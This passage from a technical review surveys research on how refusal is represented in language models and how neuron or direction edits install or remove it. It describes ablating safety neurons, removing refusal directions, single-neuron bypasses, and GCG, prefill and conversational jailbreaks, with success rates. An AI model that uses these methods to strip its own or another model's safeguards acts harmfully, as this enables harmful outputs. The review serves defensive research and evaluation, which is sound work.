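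A broken model's score depends on the measure. If refusals are detected by stock phrases, the model seems to comply with everything, while a judge instructed to treat a generic non-answer as a refusal may rate it perfectly safe. Checking a judge against human labels doesn't necessarily cover this case. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), for example, excluded empty and degenerate outputs before comparing its refusal labels with those of human readers.

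Li, Zhang and colleagues removed 500 directions from the residual stream of Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead of silencing neurons. Refusals, measured by stock phrases, fell by 27 points, but perplexity rose nearly twelvefold. They attribute the result to the model's loss of capability and don't count it as evidence about safety.

A convincing ablation needs controls for all of these problems:

- Researchers should silence random units in the same layers, matched in number and preferably in typical activation, and have that model write full answers too. Liu, Li and Wu measured only the margin in this control, because a change of under 1 per cent made a change in behaviour implausible. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared single neurons with controls, which doesn't show what silencing 88 random ones together would do.
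- The altered model should still answer harmless requests and solve problems that require several correct steps. Low perplexity isn't enough, as Eswar and colleagues found when their edits left perplexity almost unchanged but badly damaged arithmetic.
- A judge should read complete answers and have separate categories for useful help, refusal, a warning without help, and unusable text.
- People should check a sample of answers from the altered model as well as the intact one, because a method that recognises ordinary refusals may fail on unusual ones.
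- The test prompts should be new, and so should the measure. Counting apologies is circular if researchers selected the neurons by their effect on the word "Sorry".
- The result should hold when researchers set the neurons to typical values from harmless prompts as well as to zero, which may be an unnatural value for them.

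## Backup neurons and competing sets

Testing neurons one at a time can easily mislead researchers. A neuron may contribute to refusal even if the model still refuses when it is silenced, because another neuron may do the same job. If silencing a neuron stops the model from refusing, that neuron may still be only one of several that the model needs to refuse.

### Two neurons that can replace each other

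Suppose neurons C and D each add 1.0 to a model's refusal total, and the model refuses when the total reaches 0.8. With both intact, the total is 2.0. Silencing either one leaves 1.0, so the model still refuses, but silencing both brings the total to 0 and the model stops refusing. Both neurons therefore look irrelevant when tested separately, although refusal requires at least one of them.

If refusal required 1.5, silencing either neuron would end it. Two researchers who each tested a different neuron could then both claim to have found the refusal neuron.

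Measuring the total instead of counting refusals helps, because the total falls from 2.0 to 1.0 when C is silent. But it doesn't show how the two neurons are related. The table gives the total for three possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Intact | C silenced | D silenced | Both silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity: C and D each add 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Backup: C adds 1.0, and D adds 1.0 only when C is silent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
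| Counterweight: C adds 1.0, D subtracts half of what C adds, and other neurons add 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

With C silenced, the total is 1.0 in all three cases. D is a backup neuron only in the second case, where it starts to contribute because C has stopped. In the third, silencing C lowers the total by only 0.5, half of C's contribution, because D's negative contribution disappears at the same time. A researcher has to measure D before and after silencing C to distinguish these cases.

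### Compensation after ablation

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how a seven-billion-parameter language model compensates for a removed layer as it completes 1,209 factual statements. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because removing a layer can also disrupt later ones.

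Removing an attention layer often lowered the score of the model's preferred token by less than the layer had contributed, for two reasons. First, a later attention layer often added more to that token's score. The researchers named this after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads. Second, late MLPs normally lowered the token's score, and they lowered it less once the attention layer was gone. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score, so an ablation there would show only about 30 per cent of what the layer had contributed.

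It is unclear why models compensate for damage they never suffer in use. Some training methods switch off random parts of a network, which would encourage spare capacity, but this model was trained without them. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may sometimes break components by accident.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that several model families compensate when a single attention head is removed. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and it sometimes exceeded the effect lost. Part of it came from the normalisation step before the final matrix, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If removing a head shortens the stream by 10 per cent, the rescaling multiplies everything that remains by 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so the other contributions grow even though no component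 has taken over the head's function.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much apparent compensation comes from counterweights that were already active before the ablation. In their true-or-false task, they altered the one or two most influential neurons by different doses and measured how much each later unit contributed to the correct verdict. The contributions approximately followed a straight line:

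contribution = baseline + *γ* × dose

The dose uses the scale described earlier, where +1 leaves the influential neurons unaltered. A unit with a negative *γ* is a counterweight. It opposes the influential neurons' signal, and opposes it less as the signal weakens. A backup that switched on only after a loss would instead give a flat line followed by a rise.

Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation in contributions at other doses, depending on the model. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the response in the cases checked.

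This is good evidence for counterweights in that task, but all 81 units came from a search for words about truth and falsity, so other units might behave like true backups. Ahmad and colleagues also did not study refusal. If refusal works the same way, researchers could find the counterweights in an intact model by looking for neurons that push towards compliance whenever a particular refusal neuron is active.

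### Refusal features that switch on

The most direct evidence of compensation in refusal comes from *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), which studied sparse autoencoder features, not neurons, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Many of the features that the models seemed to need for refusing were inactive on the prompts in question (77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma).

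When Prakash and colleagues suppressed the full sets of features, refusal ended on roughly 600 of 861 harmful prompts in Llama and 280 in Gemma, compared with 372 and 103 when they suppressed only the active features. Suppressing an inactive feature should have no effect, so they conclude that some inactive features switch on when the active ones are suppressed and keep the refusal going.

They then looked at where the silent features became active. In Llama, 74 per cent switched on at formatting tokens, and about 97 per cent of those did so at the marker that opens the text. This is an odd place for a backup, because a language model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so nothing computed at the opening marker can depend on the request that follows. The features might still affect refusal, since later positions can draw on the marker through attention. But they can't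 be detecting harm there, and their activity may be a side effect of the disturbance. In Gemma the features switched on at a wider range of tokens, so this objection is weaker.

Another experiment links Gemma's silent features to refusal more directly. When Prakash and colleagues forced them on during harmless requests, Gemma called meditation "a serious and potentially harmful practice", and at higher values it refused to discuss it. Llama produced only an occasional stray "no".

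Suppressing an equal number of random active features ended no refusals in Llama and five in Gemma. This control shows that the selected features matter as a set, but it doesn't test whether the silent ones are special. Testing that would require counting how many randomly chosen silent features also switch on after the same suppression. The repeated search in vision-language models leaves a similar doubt.

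### Overlap between safety regions

If several groups of neurons can support refusal, two searches may return different lists without either being wrong. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how much such lists change when the harmful prompts used to find them change. They compared four published methods. The method of Wei and colleagues selects single weights, and that of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues selects rows and columns of weight matrices. Of the other two, one selects weights in a small added adapter and the other selects whole layers.

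Li and colleagues ran each method on ten sets of prompts and compared the ten resulting "safety regions" by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = components in all ten regions / components in at least one region

An IoU of 1 means the ten regions are identical, and 0 means no component is in all ten. The overlap was then measured again after removing from each region the components that the same method identified as important for ordinary helpful answers. The table shows the range across models and settings.

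| What the method selects | IoU | IoU without components for ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single weights, by gradient | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Single weights, by size and activity | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Adapter weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Li and colleagues could reproduce only the first stage of the method that selects layers. That stage pointed to similar middle layers across datasets, but they could not get a consistent final set.

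These numbers understate the overlap, because a component counts only if it is in all ten regions. If ten lists of 100 neurons have 90 neurons in common and ten unique to each list, any two lists share 90 of their 100 neurons, but the IoU across all ten is 90/190, or 0.47. For rows and columns in Llama 2, the IoU was 0.62, so between 64 and 94 per cent of an average region was common to all ten, depending on how often the other components recur. Removing components for ordinary answers lowered the IoU to 0.16, or between 17 and 66 per cent of an average region. The regions therefore did have a common part, but much of it was not specific to safety.

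The choice of prompts clearly affected the overlap. For rows and columns in Llama 3, nine of the ten prompt sets came from the same collection. The second kind of overlap fell by 3.3 per cent when the last set added was from that collection, and by 23.7 per cent when it was the set from elsewhere. Ten unrelated sets would probably have overlapped even less.

Low overlap doesn't show that the lists are ineffective. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.01 to the refusal total, and the model again needs 0.8 to refuse. Silencing any 21 of them leaves 0.79 and ends refusal. Four researchers could each list 21 of these neurons with none in common. The lists would have an IoU of 0, and all four would work. Something similar may explain why two attribution methods in Eswar and colleagues' audit both installed refusal with largely different rows.

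The results count more strongly against the idea of a fixed safety region that a developer could freeze before fine-tuning. Which components the developer froze would depend partly on the prompts used to find them, and other components might support the same behaviour or help to undo it. Li and colleagues suggest that other neurons might take over from a frozen region, but they compared only the lists and did not test this.

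### Effects that are too small or don't add up

In the example with 100 neurons, silencing one lowers the total by 1 per cent, which a real experiment could easily miss. Mishra (2026) encountered this problem in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, a study of arithmetic reasoning, not safety. Mishra silenced neurons in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 250,880 neurons, and measured the change in loss on the model's written reasoning.

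The median effect of a single neuron was 0.000024. Rounding errors could produce changes of about 0.0001, so most single-neuron effects were too small to measure. Mishra also split the problems into two halves, ranked groups of neurons by their effects on each half, and compared the rankings.

| Neurons silenced together | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
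| 100 | 0.78 |

The single-neuron effects also failed to predict the group effects. Silencing 100 neurons together raised the loss in 45 of 50 groups, but the sum of the individual effects was negative in all 50. Mishra attributes this to individual effects cancelling. However, the sum of 100 effects that are each below the measurement floor is mostly error. Purely random errors would make the sum negative in about half of the groups, so a negative sum in all 50 points to either a real interaction or a consistent measurement bias, and the data don't show which.

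A search for refusal neurons can go wrong in the same way. Researchers should measure how large an effect rounding alone can produce, compare rankings from separate sets of prompts, and silence the selected neurons together. Adding up single-neuron results does not reliably give the combined effect, as the example of neurons C and D shows.

Some refusal neurons could still have measurable effects despite Mishra's finding, because a median over 250,000 neurons can hide a few exceptional ones. The loss also covers a long passage of reasoning, whereas the refusal margin concerns the start of one answer, where a few neurons can have more influence. For example, perturbation probing selected nearly the same 50 neurons from separate halves of the prompts, and one or two neurons dominated Ahmad and colleagues' true-or-false task. The number of neurons needed for a measurable effect therefore depends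 on the behaviour and on how researchers measure it.

### One direction or several

Researchers also disagree about how concentrated refusal is in the residual stream. The 2024 result suggested a single refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged this by searching for other directions that make a model refuse when added and stop it refusing when removed. They found whole cones of such directions. A cone consists of every combination

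*k*₁*b*₁ + *k*₂*b*₂ + … with no *k* below zero and at least one above it

where *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on are perpendicular vectors. With two vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, although more of the directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

Perpendicular directions need not be separate mechanisms. Removing one leaves the component along the other unchanged at that point in the model, but that component can change in later layers, which take the altered residual stream as input. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also became weaker in later layers. They therefore set a stricter test, in which removing either direction must leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to passing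 and still affected refusal, and removing them together had a larger effect than removing one.

This is fairly strong evidence that refusal can be altered in several ways. It is weaker evidence that the model ordinarily uses several mechanisms, because the search looked for directions that alter refusal, whether or not the model relies on them. The researchers also trained all the directions towards the same example answers, which they acknowledge may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

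Joad and colleagues compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime-related requests, of incomplete questions and of questions that treat the model as a person. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. Adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike, but removing them gave very different results. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the direction for any single kind of refusal stopped no more than about 14 per cent of the refusals in a mixed test, while removing a direction calculated from all 11 kinds stopped 81 per cent.

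A shared component would explain this. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared component and one of its own, equal in length, and all the components are perpendicular to each other. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Removing one direction takes away only half of the shared signal, and the rest may be enough for a refusal. Averaging all 11 directions keeps the shared component at full length but shrinks the others, so removing the average takes away 92 per cent of the shared signal.

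The similarities alone don't prove that refusals have a common core, since Joad and colleagues measured most of the directions from the same group of harmless prompts. If that group and two unrelated groups of refused prompts were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions from the harmless group would be 60 degrees apart, which also gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. The interventions are better evidence for a shared core, as is Joad and colleagues' finding that different kinds of refusal share some autoencoder features. Other features were specific to one kind or style of refusal.

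In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (November 2026), Khindkar and Povarova separated two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B. One direction distinguishes harmful requests from neutral ones, and the other distinguishes questions about the model itself, such as requests for its hidden instructions. The two directions are about 75 degrees apart.

| Features suppressed | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of questions about the model |
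|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Aligned with the harmful-request direction | 55% | 100% |
| Aligned with the self-reference direction | 95% | 35% |

The last figure partly reflects wording. According to a judge model, outright refusals of questions about the model fell only from 65 to 40 per cent, while evasive answers rose from 35 to 50 per cent. Khindkar and Povarova think the 2024 direction mixes components for different kinds of refusal. Their results fit this view, but they tested only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind in this experiment.

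### One neuron or many

Refusal can depend on many neurons but only one direction. If the 100 neurons in the earlier example all write along the same refusal direction, removing that direction eliminates the full total of 1.0, while silencing one neuron leaves 0.99. If the neurons' output vectors also have components specific to crime, hate or other subjects, researchers who study each subject separately will find several directions, and those who average over all subjects will find one.

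At the other extreme, *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing one neuron can be enough to stop refusals in some models. Such a result would show that refusal is concentrated in one neuron only if the model depends on that neuron, in which case silencing it should be enough to end refusal. The change could instead make the neuron push against refusal strongly enough to outweigh many others, even if refusal is spread widely across the model.

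Srivastava and Panda (2026) found in *Attention Is Where You Attack* that removing up to 20 attention heads, chosen for how strongly they attend to the system prompt, changed at most one refusal per model. This could be because other heads carry the same information, later layers compensate, or the ranking missed the heads that matter for refusal.

These findings can therefore all be true, though probably not of the same model. Reblitz-Richardson found that removing one direction in OLMo-3 lowered the refusal rate on a test set from 25 per cent to zero, with almost no change in the model's moral judgements. This result gives little evidence of how many neurons write along that direction, or of whether another model would behave the same way.

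To measure how concentrated refusal is in a model, researchers could silence progressively larger groups of neurons by fixing their activations at values that occur on ordinary prompts, and report how many neurons it takes to halve the refusal rate on several unrelated sets of prompts. They could then repeat the search with those neurons still silenced to count how many more they find. The result would apply only to that version of the model, since further training can spread refusal over more neurons.

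## Editing neurons to install, restore or spread refusal

If silencing a group of neurons makes a model refuse less, strengthening or retraining them might make it refuse more. Earlier studies installed refusal by zeroing rows that favour compliance, restored safer answers by patching activations, and trained selected neurons on examples of refusals. In 2026 several groups proposed further edits as defences against jailbreaks. An edit that lowers the attack success rate can still be a poor defence if the model then refuses harmless requests, loses other abilities or resists only the attacks its developers tried.

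### Strengthening neurons that push towards refusal

In September 2026, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, edited six models of about four to eight billion parameters without any training. They used 51 pairs of prompts that differ by a word, such as "bomb" and "model", and had each model answer both. At each layer, they averaged the residual stream over the tokens of the answers and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This gave them a refusal direction *d* for the layer. A neuron's score is

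score = average of *a* × (*o* · *d*) over the answers to harmful prompts

They lengthened the output vectors of the top 1 per cent of neurons by a fixed factor, which has the same effect as multiplying the neurons' activations by that factor.

Unlike activation contrast, this score accounts for the direction in which a neuron writes, but it uses only the answers to harmful prompts. Suppose two neurons each add 0.8 to the refusal total on harmful prompts, while on harmless prompts the first adds nothing and the second still adds 0.8. Both get the same score, even though strengthening the second by a quarter adds 0.2 to the total on every prompt and so brings the model closer to refusing harmless requests too. The refusal direction comes from comparing the text of refusals and helpful answers, so it partly reflects wording.

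Chu and colleagues also strengthened attention heads that attend more to the harmful word than to its harmless replacement, and heads that write along *d*. The table gives the percentage of answers under GCG that a safety classifier judged safe. GCG is an automated attack that appends a string of characters to a harmful request. The full edit is the combination of heads and neurons that worked best for each model. In the last column, the attack was optimised against the edited model.

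| Model | Original | Neurons only | Full edit | Full edit, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 96 | 99 | 98 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55 | 70 | 95 | 87 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 66 | 87 | 62 |
| Guanaco 7B | 6 | 22 | 45 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27 | 88 | 89 | 70 |
| Qwen3 4B | 53 | 91 | 100 | 89 |

Strengthening the neurons alone helped every model, and in Qwen2.5 it worked nearly as well as the full edit. In Llama 3, however, strengthening the neurons as well as the heads made the model less safe than strengthening the heads alone. Under another attack, the share of safe answers fell from 89 to 27 per cent, and the model began to answer some plainly harmful requests that it had always refused or deflected. The full edit for Llama 3 therefore leaves the neurons out. Pushing harder along the refusal direction evidently doesn't always produce more refusal, perhaps because a large change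 disrupts the later layers.

The new attacks reduced the average for the full edit from 86 to 71 per cent, still well above the original models' 43 per cent in the same test. The paper gives both 89 and 83 for Qwen3 under the new attack, and its headline average uses the lower figure. Protection varied much more between models under a conversational attack, in which another model keeps rewriting the request. Safe answers rose from 48 to 94 per cent in Qwen3 but only from 4 to 20 per cent in Qwen2.5.

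A human annotator who didn't know which answers came from edited models judged 68 per cent of the original models' answers safe and 94 per cent of the edited models'. So the gain is not an artefact of the classifier, but the annotator had instructions to count incoherent answers as safe, and some of the edited models wrote worse. Perplexity rose by 58 per cent in Llama 2 and 38 per cent in Qwen2.5. Accuracy on four multiple-choice tests fell by about 2 points on average.

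On 1,000 harmless requests that look harmful, the average refusal rate rose from 34 to 41 per cent. Chu and colleagues call the changes marginal, which is fair for some of the models but not for Mistral, where the rate rose from 32 to 48 per cent. Llama 2, initially the most cautious model, refused slightly less often than before.

It is also unclear how much the choice of neurons contributed to the edit's effect, because Chu and colleagues didn't try strengthening an equal number of random neurons for comparison. They did find that silencing the chosen neurons in the original models weakened the refusal heads' push along *d* far more than silencing random ones did.

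### What Tripwire certifies

The August 2026 paper *Tripwire* describes a different way to trigger refusal, which is to hold chosen neurons at the values they normally take on harmful prompts. It defines a neuron as one row of an MLP's gate or up matrix, so an ordinary gated neuron counts as two. The researchers recorded each neuron's activation at the end of 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary instructions and 200 exam questions. To qualify, a neuron had to be more active on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones, pass a statistical test of that difference, and have a low value of

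ρ = (exam mean − ordinary mean) / (harmful mean − ordinary mean)

If a neuron averages 1 on ordinary instructions, 5 on harmful prompts and 2 on exam questions, ρ is 0.25 and the neuron qualifies. If it instead averages 4 on exam questions, ρ is 0.75, and the method rejects it as generally important. The researchers ranked the qualifying neurons by how often a randomly chosen harmful prompt activates them more than a randomly chosen ordinary one. In most models they kept the top 1,000 or 2,500.

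These neurons are called "certified" because they pass the statistical test. Qwen2.5-7B has about 1.06 million neurons under this definition, so if each were tested at the 5 per cent level, about 53,000 would pass by chance even if none really differed. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for this by making the threshold stricter, so that on average no more than 5 per cent of the neurons that pass should be false discoveries.

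However, a false discovery here means a neuron whose average activity doesn't differ between harmful and ordinary prompts. The certificate doesn't cover the neuron's effect on refusal, so neuron A in the toy model could pass. The test also doesn't narrow the search much. The researchers note that almost every neuron's activity differs statistically between the two kinds of prompt, which is why they needed to rank the neurons and keep a fixed number.

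The edit then fixes each chosen neuron at its average activation for harmful prompts, at every token, so no wording of a request can lower it. The permanent version applies to all requests and works by setting the neuron's weights to zero and adding a constant. The gated version applies only when a classifier that uses the same neurons as input labels the request harmful. The table shows the results for the larger set of neurons. Attack success is an average over four attacks, and the ordinary questions come from MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. The original models refused none of these questions.

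| Model | Attack success, original | Gated | Permanent | Ordinary questions refused, gated | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.0% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 3.1% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.1% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 3.8% | 17.5% |

The gated version is the more practical defence, but it reveals less about the neurons, because once a classifier has recognised a harmful request, the developer could return a stock refusal without altering any neuron. The permanent version is the better test. It shows that holding these neurons at their harmful values is enough to trigger refusals, but the refusals are indiscriminate. Llama 3.1 refused nearly a third of ordinary questions, which is far worse than refusing requests that merely look dangerous, and its MT-Bench score fell from 6.60 to 4.84.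 With 1,000 neurons held this way, it refused 8.8 per cent of ordinary questions, and attacks still succeeded only 1.1 per cent of the time.

*Tripwire* compares its neurons with others chosen using the weights of a trained classifier, but the two groups differ in size. In Llama 3.1, the classifier's 10,811 neurons made the model refuse half of the ordinary questions. It is hard to tell whether those neurons were worse choices or there were too many of them. In Llama 2, where the sizes were closer, the classifier's neurons caused fewer unnecessary refusals than Tripwire's larger set but let more attacks through. *Tripwire* does not include a comparison with random neurons held at their harmful averages.

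### Tuning only the chosen neurons

An edit can also train the chosen neurons and leave the rest of the model unchanged. In April 2026, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, did this in three models that process images and text, using harmful requests in ten languages. Their score for a neuron is

score = | average *a* | × length of *o*

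Multiplying a neuron's average activation on harmful requests by the length of its output vector gives the average size of what it writes to the residual stream. Both factors are needed because a neuron can respond strongly to harmful requests but change the residual stream little if its output vector is short, and a long output vector has no effect when the neuron is inactive.

Like Zhao and colleagues' measure of importance, the score ignores the direction of *o*, so it can't distinguish a push towards refusal from one towards compliance. It can also miss neurons whose positive and negative activations cancel out, because it averages them before taking the size.

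Shi and colleagues took the top 3 per cent of neurons in each layer on harmful requests and discarded any that were also in the top 3 per cent on harmless ones. When measuring activity on harmful requests, they added an instruction that called the content harmful and told the model to refuse. Some of the neurons they found may therefore respond to the instruction to refuse rather than to the harm in the request.

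They then trained the gate and up vectors of the chosen neurons on safe answers, changing about 0.03 per cent of the model's parameters. They kept the output vectors fixed, so training could change when and how strongly a neuron is active, but not the line along which its output lies. The table shows the attack success rate in Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over the ten languages. The random neurons match the chosen ones in number and layer.

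| Version | Harm mainly in the image | Harm mainly in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.7% | 19.6% |
| Chosen neurons silenced | 51.2% | 58.4% |
| Random neurons silenced | 26.1% | 20.7% |
| Chosen neurons trained | 6.2% | 5.5% |
| Random neurons trained | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| Conventional tuning, no selection | 7.2% | 6.9% |

The silencing results are good evidence that the model's safety depends on the chosen neurons as a group. But training random neurons instead achieved 94 per cent of the improvement on image requests and 87 per cent on text requests. These figures contradict Shi and colleagues' claim that the chosen neurons are irreplaceable as targets for tuning.

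The two results are compatible because training can use whichever neurons it is allowed to change. If a random neuron's output vector has even a small component towards refusal, training can make the neuron active on harmful requests, and thousands of such neurons can add up to a large effect. This may also explain why it mattered so little that the score ignores direction. Tuning neurons identified in another language also worked. In some cases, tuning neurons identified in Chinese or German made responses to French or Spanish requests safer than tuning the language's own neurons did.

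The gains carried over to requests and attacks that Shi and colleagues hadn't used in training. Attack success fell from 5.7 to 2.5 per cent in Korean, which was not one of the ten languages, and from 10.4 to 0.3 per cent under GCG. Over-refusal hardly changed. The tuned model refused 2 per cent of the harmless but dangerous-looking requests in XSTest, compared with none before tuning.

Restricting the training may do more to protect a model's other abilities than to make it safer. Conventional tuning lowered LLaVA's score on a test of reasoning about images from 47.1 to 30.0, while tuning only the chosen neurons raised it to 51.0. The other two models lost at most about a point on this test or on arithmetic. But conventional tuning changed almost four times as many parameters, and the comparison with random neurons covers only safety, so training a random 3 per cent of neurons might preserve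 other abilities just as well.

### Training a model to refuse without its safety neurons

Strengthening a small group of neurons may make a model more dependent on them. If someone who has the weights silences that group, the benefit of the edit disappears. Three studies instead silenced the components that a model was using to refuse and trained it to refuse without them.

Suppose a model refuses because of neuron C. Training with C silenced can teach the model to refuse using neuron D. If C still works after training, the model can then refuse with either one silenced. But depending on the details of the training, the model might stop using C and rely entirely on D. A second round of training that silences only D could also let the model go back to relying on C without learning anything new.

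| Study | Silenced during training | Chosen by | Choice repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalson and Hong | Directions in the residual stream | Optimised effect on refusal | Ten rounds, with all earlier directions still removed |
| *No Single Neuron of Failure* | Neurons | Estimated effect on the loss for refusals | Never, but other neurons are silenced at random |
| Gao and colleagues | Units in each layer | Weights of a classifier for harmful prompts | At regular intervals, with a new list each time |

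Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, work with directions, not neurons. Their name for the method comes from safety engineering, where a system that fails closed blocks access when a part breaks. In each round, they search for a direction whose removal stops the model refusing, add it to the list and remove everything on the list at once:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *q*₁) *q*₁ − (*x* · *q*₂) *q*₂ − …

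Here *q*₁, *q*₂, … are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the directions found so far. The training objective has two parts: the model must reproduce its own earlier refusals of harmful requests when the directions are removed, and its predictions on harmless requests must stay close to the original model's when nothing is removed.

Training cut the average success rate of six attacks on five models from 28 to 1.6 per cent. Removing all ten training directions from Llama 3 raised the share of harmful answers from 0 to only 1 per cent. Coalson and Hong also trained a version in which each round removed only the newest direction. That version learned several directions that could trigger refusal, but removing all of them raised the share of harmful answers to 97 per cent. It therefore seems essential to remove the earlier directions in each round as well.

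Not all ten directions work as backups, though. Those from the last five rounds were hardly active on harmful prompts in the finished model, and Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds taught the model a mechanism that no single direction captures. The trained Llama 3 also gave harmful content more than 80 per cent of the time when an attacker supplied the first few words of a compliant answer.

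General accuracy fell by less than a point in every model, but two models refused many more harmless requests. Llama 2 answered 46 per cent of harmless XSTest requests, down from 72, and Gemma 2 9B answered 76 per cent, down from 100. The share changed by at most 10 points in the other three models. These figures come from only 50 requests, and the training data included 200 others from XSTest, so over-refusal might be worse on unfamiliar kinds of request.

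### Silencing neurons once or repeatedly

*No Single Neuron of Failure* calls its method Distributed Safety Alignment. The method uses gradients to estimate which neurons support refusal and silences the top 8,000 throughout training. At each step, it also silences a random selection of the others to keep refusal from concentrating in another small group. The model learns to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones with these neurons silenced. Training changes only the MLP weights, and no neurons are silenced afterwards.

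The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests each model answered, before and after the researchers pruned its safety neurons in their most severe test. The middle column is for models with ordinary safety training.

| Model | Original, intact | Original, pruned | Ordinary safety training, pruned | Distributed, intact | Distributed, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 248 | 175 | 1 | 30 |
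| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 279 | 245 | 0 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5 | 270 | 255 | 0 | 18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 210 | 131 | 0 | 37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 176 | 22 | 0 | 7 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary safety training eliminated harmful answers while the model was intact, but pruning brought back 245 of them, compared with 9 after distributed training. Two models can therefore seem equally safe when intact but differ greatly in how easily pruning makes them unsafe. In Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary training had already achieved most of the robustness, so the advantage of distributed training depends on the model.

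Scores on science questions, arithmetic and truthfulness stayed the same or rose. Qwen2.5-7B's arithmetic score rose from 73.6 to 80.7 per cent. This gain probably comes largely from the training data, because ordinary safety training raised the score to 78.0 per cent. These tests don't measure whether the model refuses more harmless requests.

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, add the defence while a developer is fine-tuning a model for some other task. They regularly train a simple classifier on each layer's activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts, and silence the units with the largest weights towards "harmful". The safety objective is

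loss = refusal loss (intact) + refusal loss (units silenced) + difference between the two sets of predictions

The last term discourages strange predictions when the units are silent, even if the refusal itself is right. The developer's task has a separate loss. If the safety and task updates conflict, the method picks one at random and removes the part that conflicts with the other.

Gao and colleagues report that attack success fell to near zero in three models under six kinds of attack, including some by attackers who knew the defence, while accuracy on the developer's task held up. They attribute this to refreshing the list, which should spread safety information across more and more units.

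There are reasons to doubt this explanation. The classifier finds units that help to detect harm, and silencing them may barely affect refusal. Many other units probably carry the same information, since Chen and colleagues could predict harmful answers almost as well from random neurons as from safety neurons. The list also has a fixed length, so when new units enter it, others leave and become available again. The version of Fail-Closed Alignment that removed only the newest direction was similar, and its refusals collapsed when Coalson and Hong removed all the directions together. Gao and colleagues also train the model towards a single stock apology, which may teach it the wording more than the decision to refuse.

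### Robustness to a different selector

A model trained to refuse even with one set of neurons disabled could still depend on other neurons that a different method would find. A fair test therefore has to select neurons again after training, preferably by a different criterion.

Coalson and Hong tested another way of finding directions and another kind of component. They trained models with directions found by optimisation, then calculated the ordinary refusal direction in four of the trained models. Removing it produced harmful answers to at most 1.5 per cent of requests, compared with 60 to 92 per cent in the original models. A new direction found by optimisation was more effective against the trained Llama 3, producing harmful answers to 17 per cent of requests, compared with 93 per cent in the original.

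They also silenced individual components, chosen by a version of Wei and colleagues' method, which excludes components that matter for ordinary tasks. In three of the four original models, attack success reached at least 85 per cent with a loss of accuracy below 8 per cent. The models trained against the removal of directions lost about 19 per cent of their accuracy before attack success passed 85 per cent, so the training also gave some protection against silencing individual components, though it was far from complete.

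Coalson and Hong counted stock phrases in this test, so damaged text could be counted as compliance and make the trained models look less safe than they were. They also ranked components with Wanda, which did very badly in Eswar and colleagues' audit. A selector based on attribution might find more damaging targets, so the test could also make the models look safer than they were.

*No Single Neuron of Failure* selects neurons for its pruning tests with the method from SafeNeuron, an earlier defence, rather than with the gradient score used in training. It also tests selectors based on gradients, Wanda and ablation. The case for NeuronGuard is weaker on this point because the main neuron-level attack it is tested against ranks neurons by the weights of linear classifiers, as NeuronGuard itself does. Its tests against attackers who know the defence are useful, but they don't replace a comparison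 across several independent selectors.

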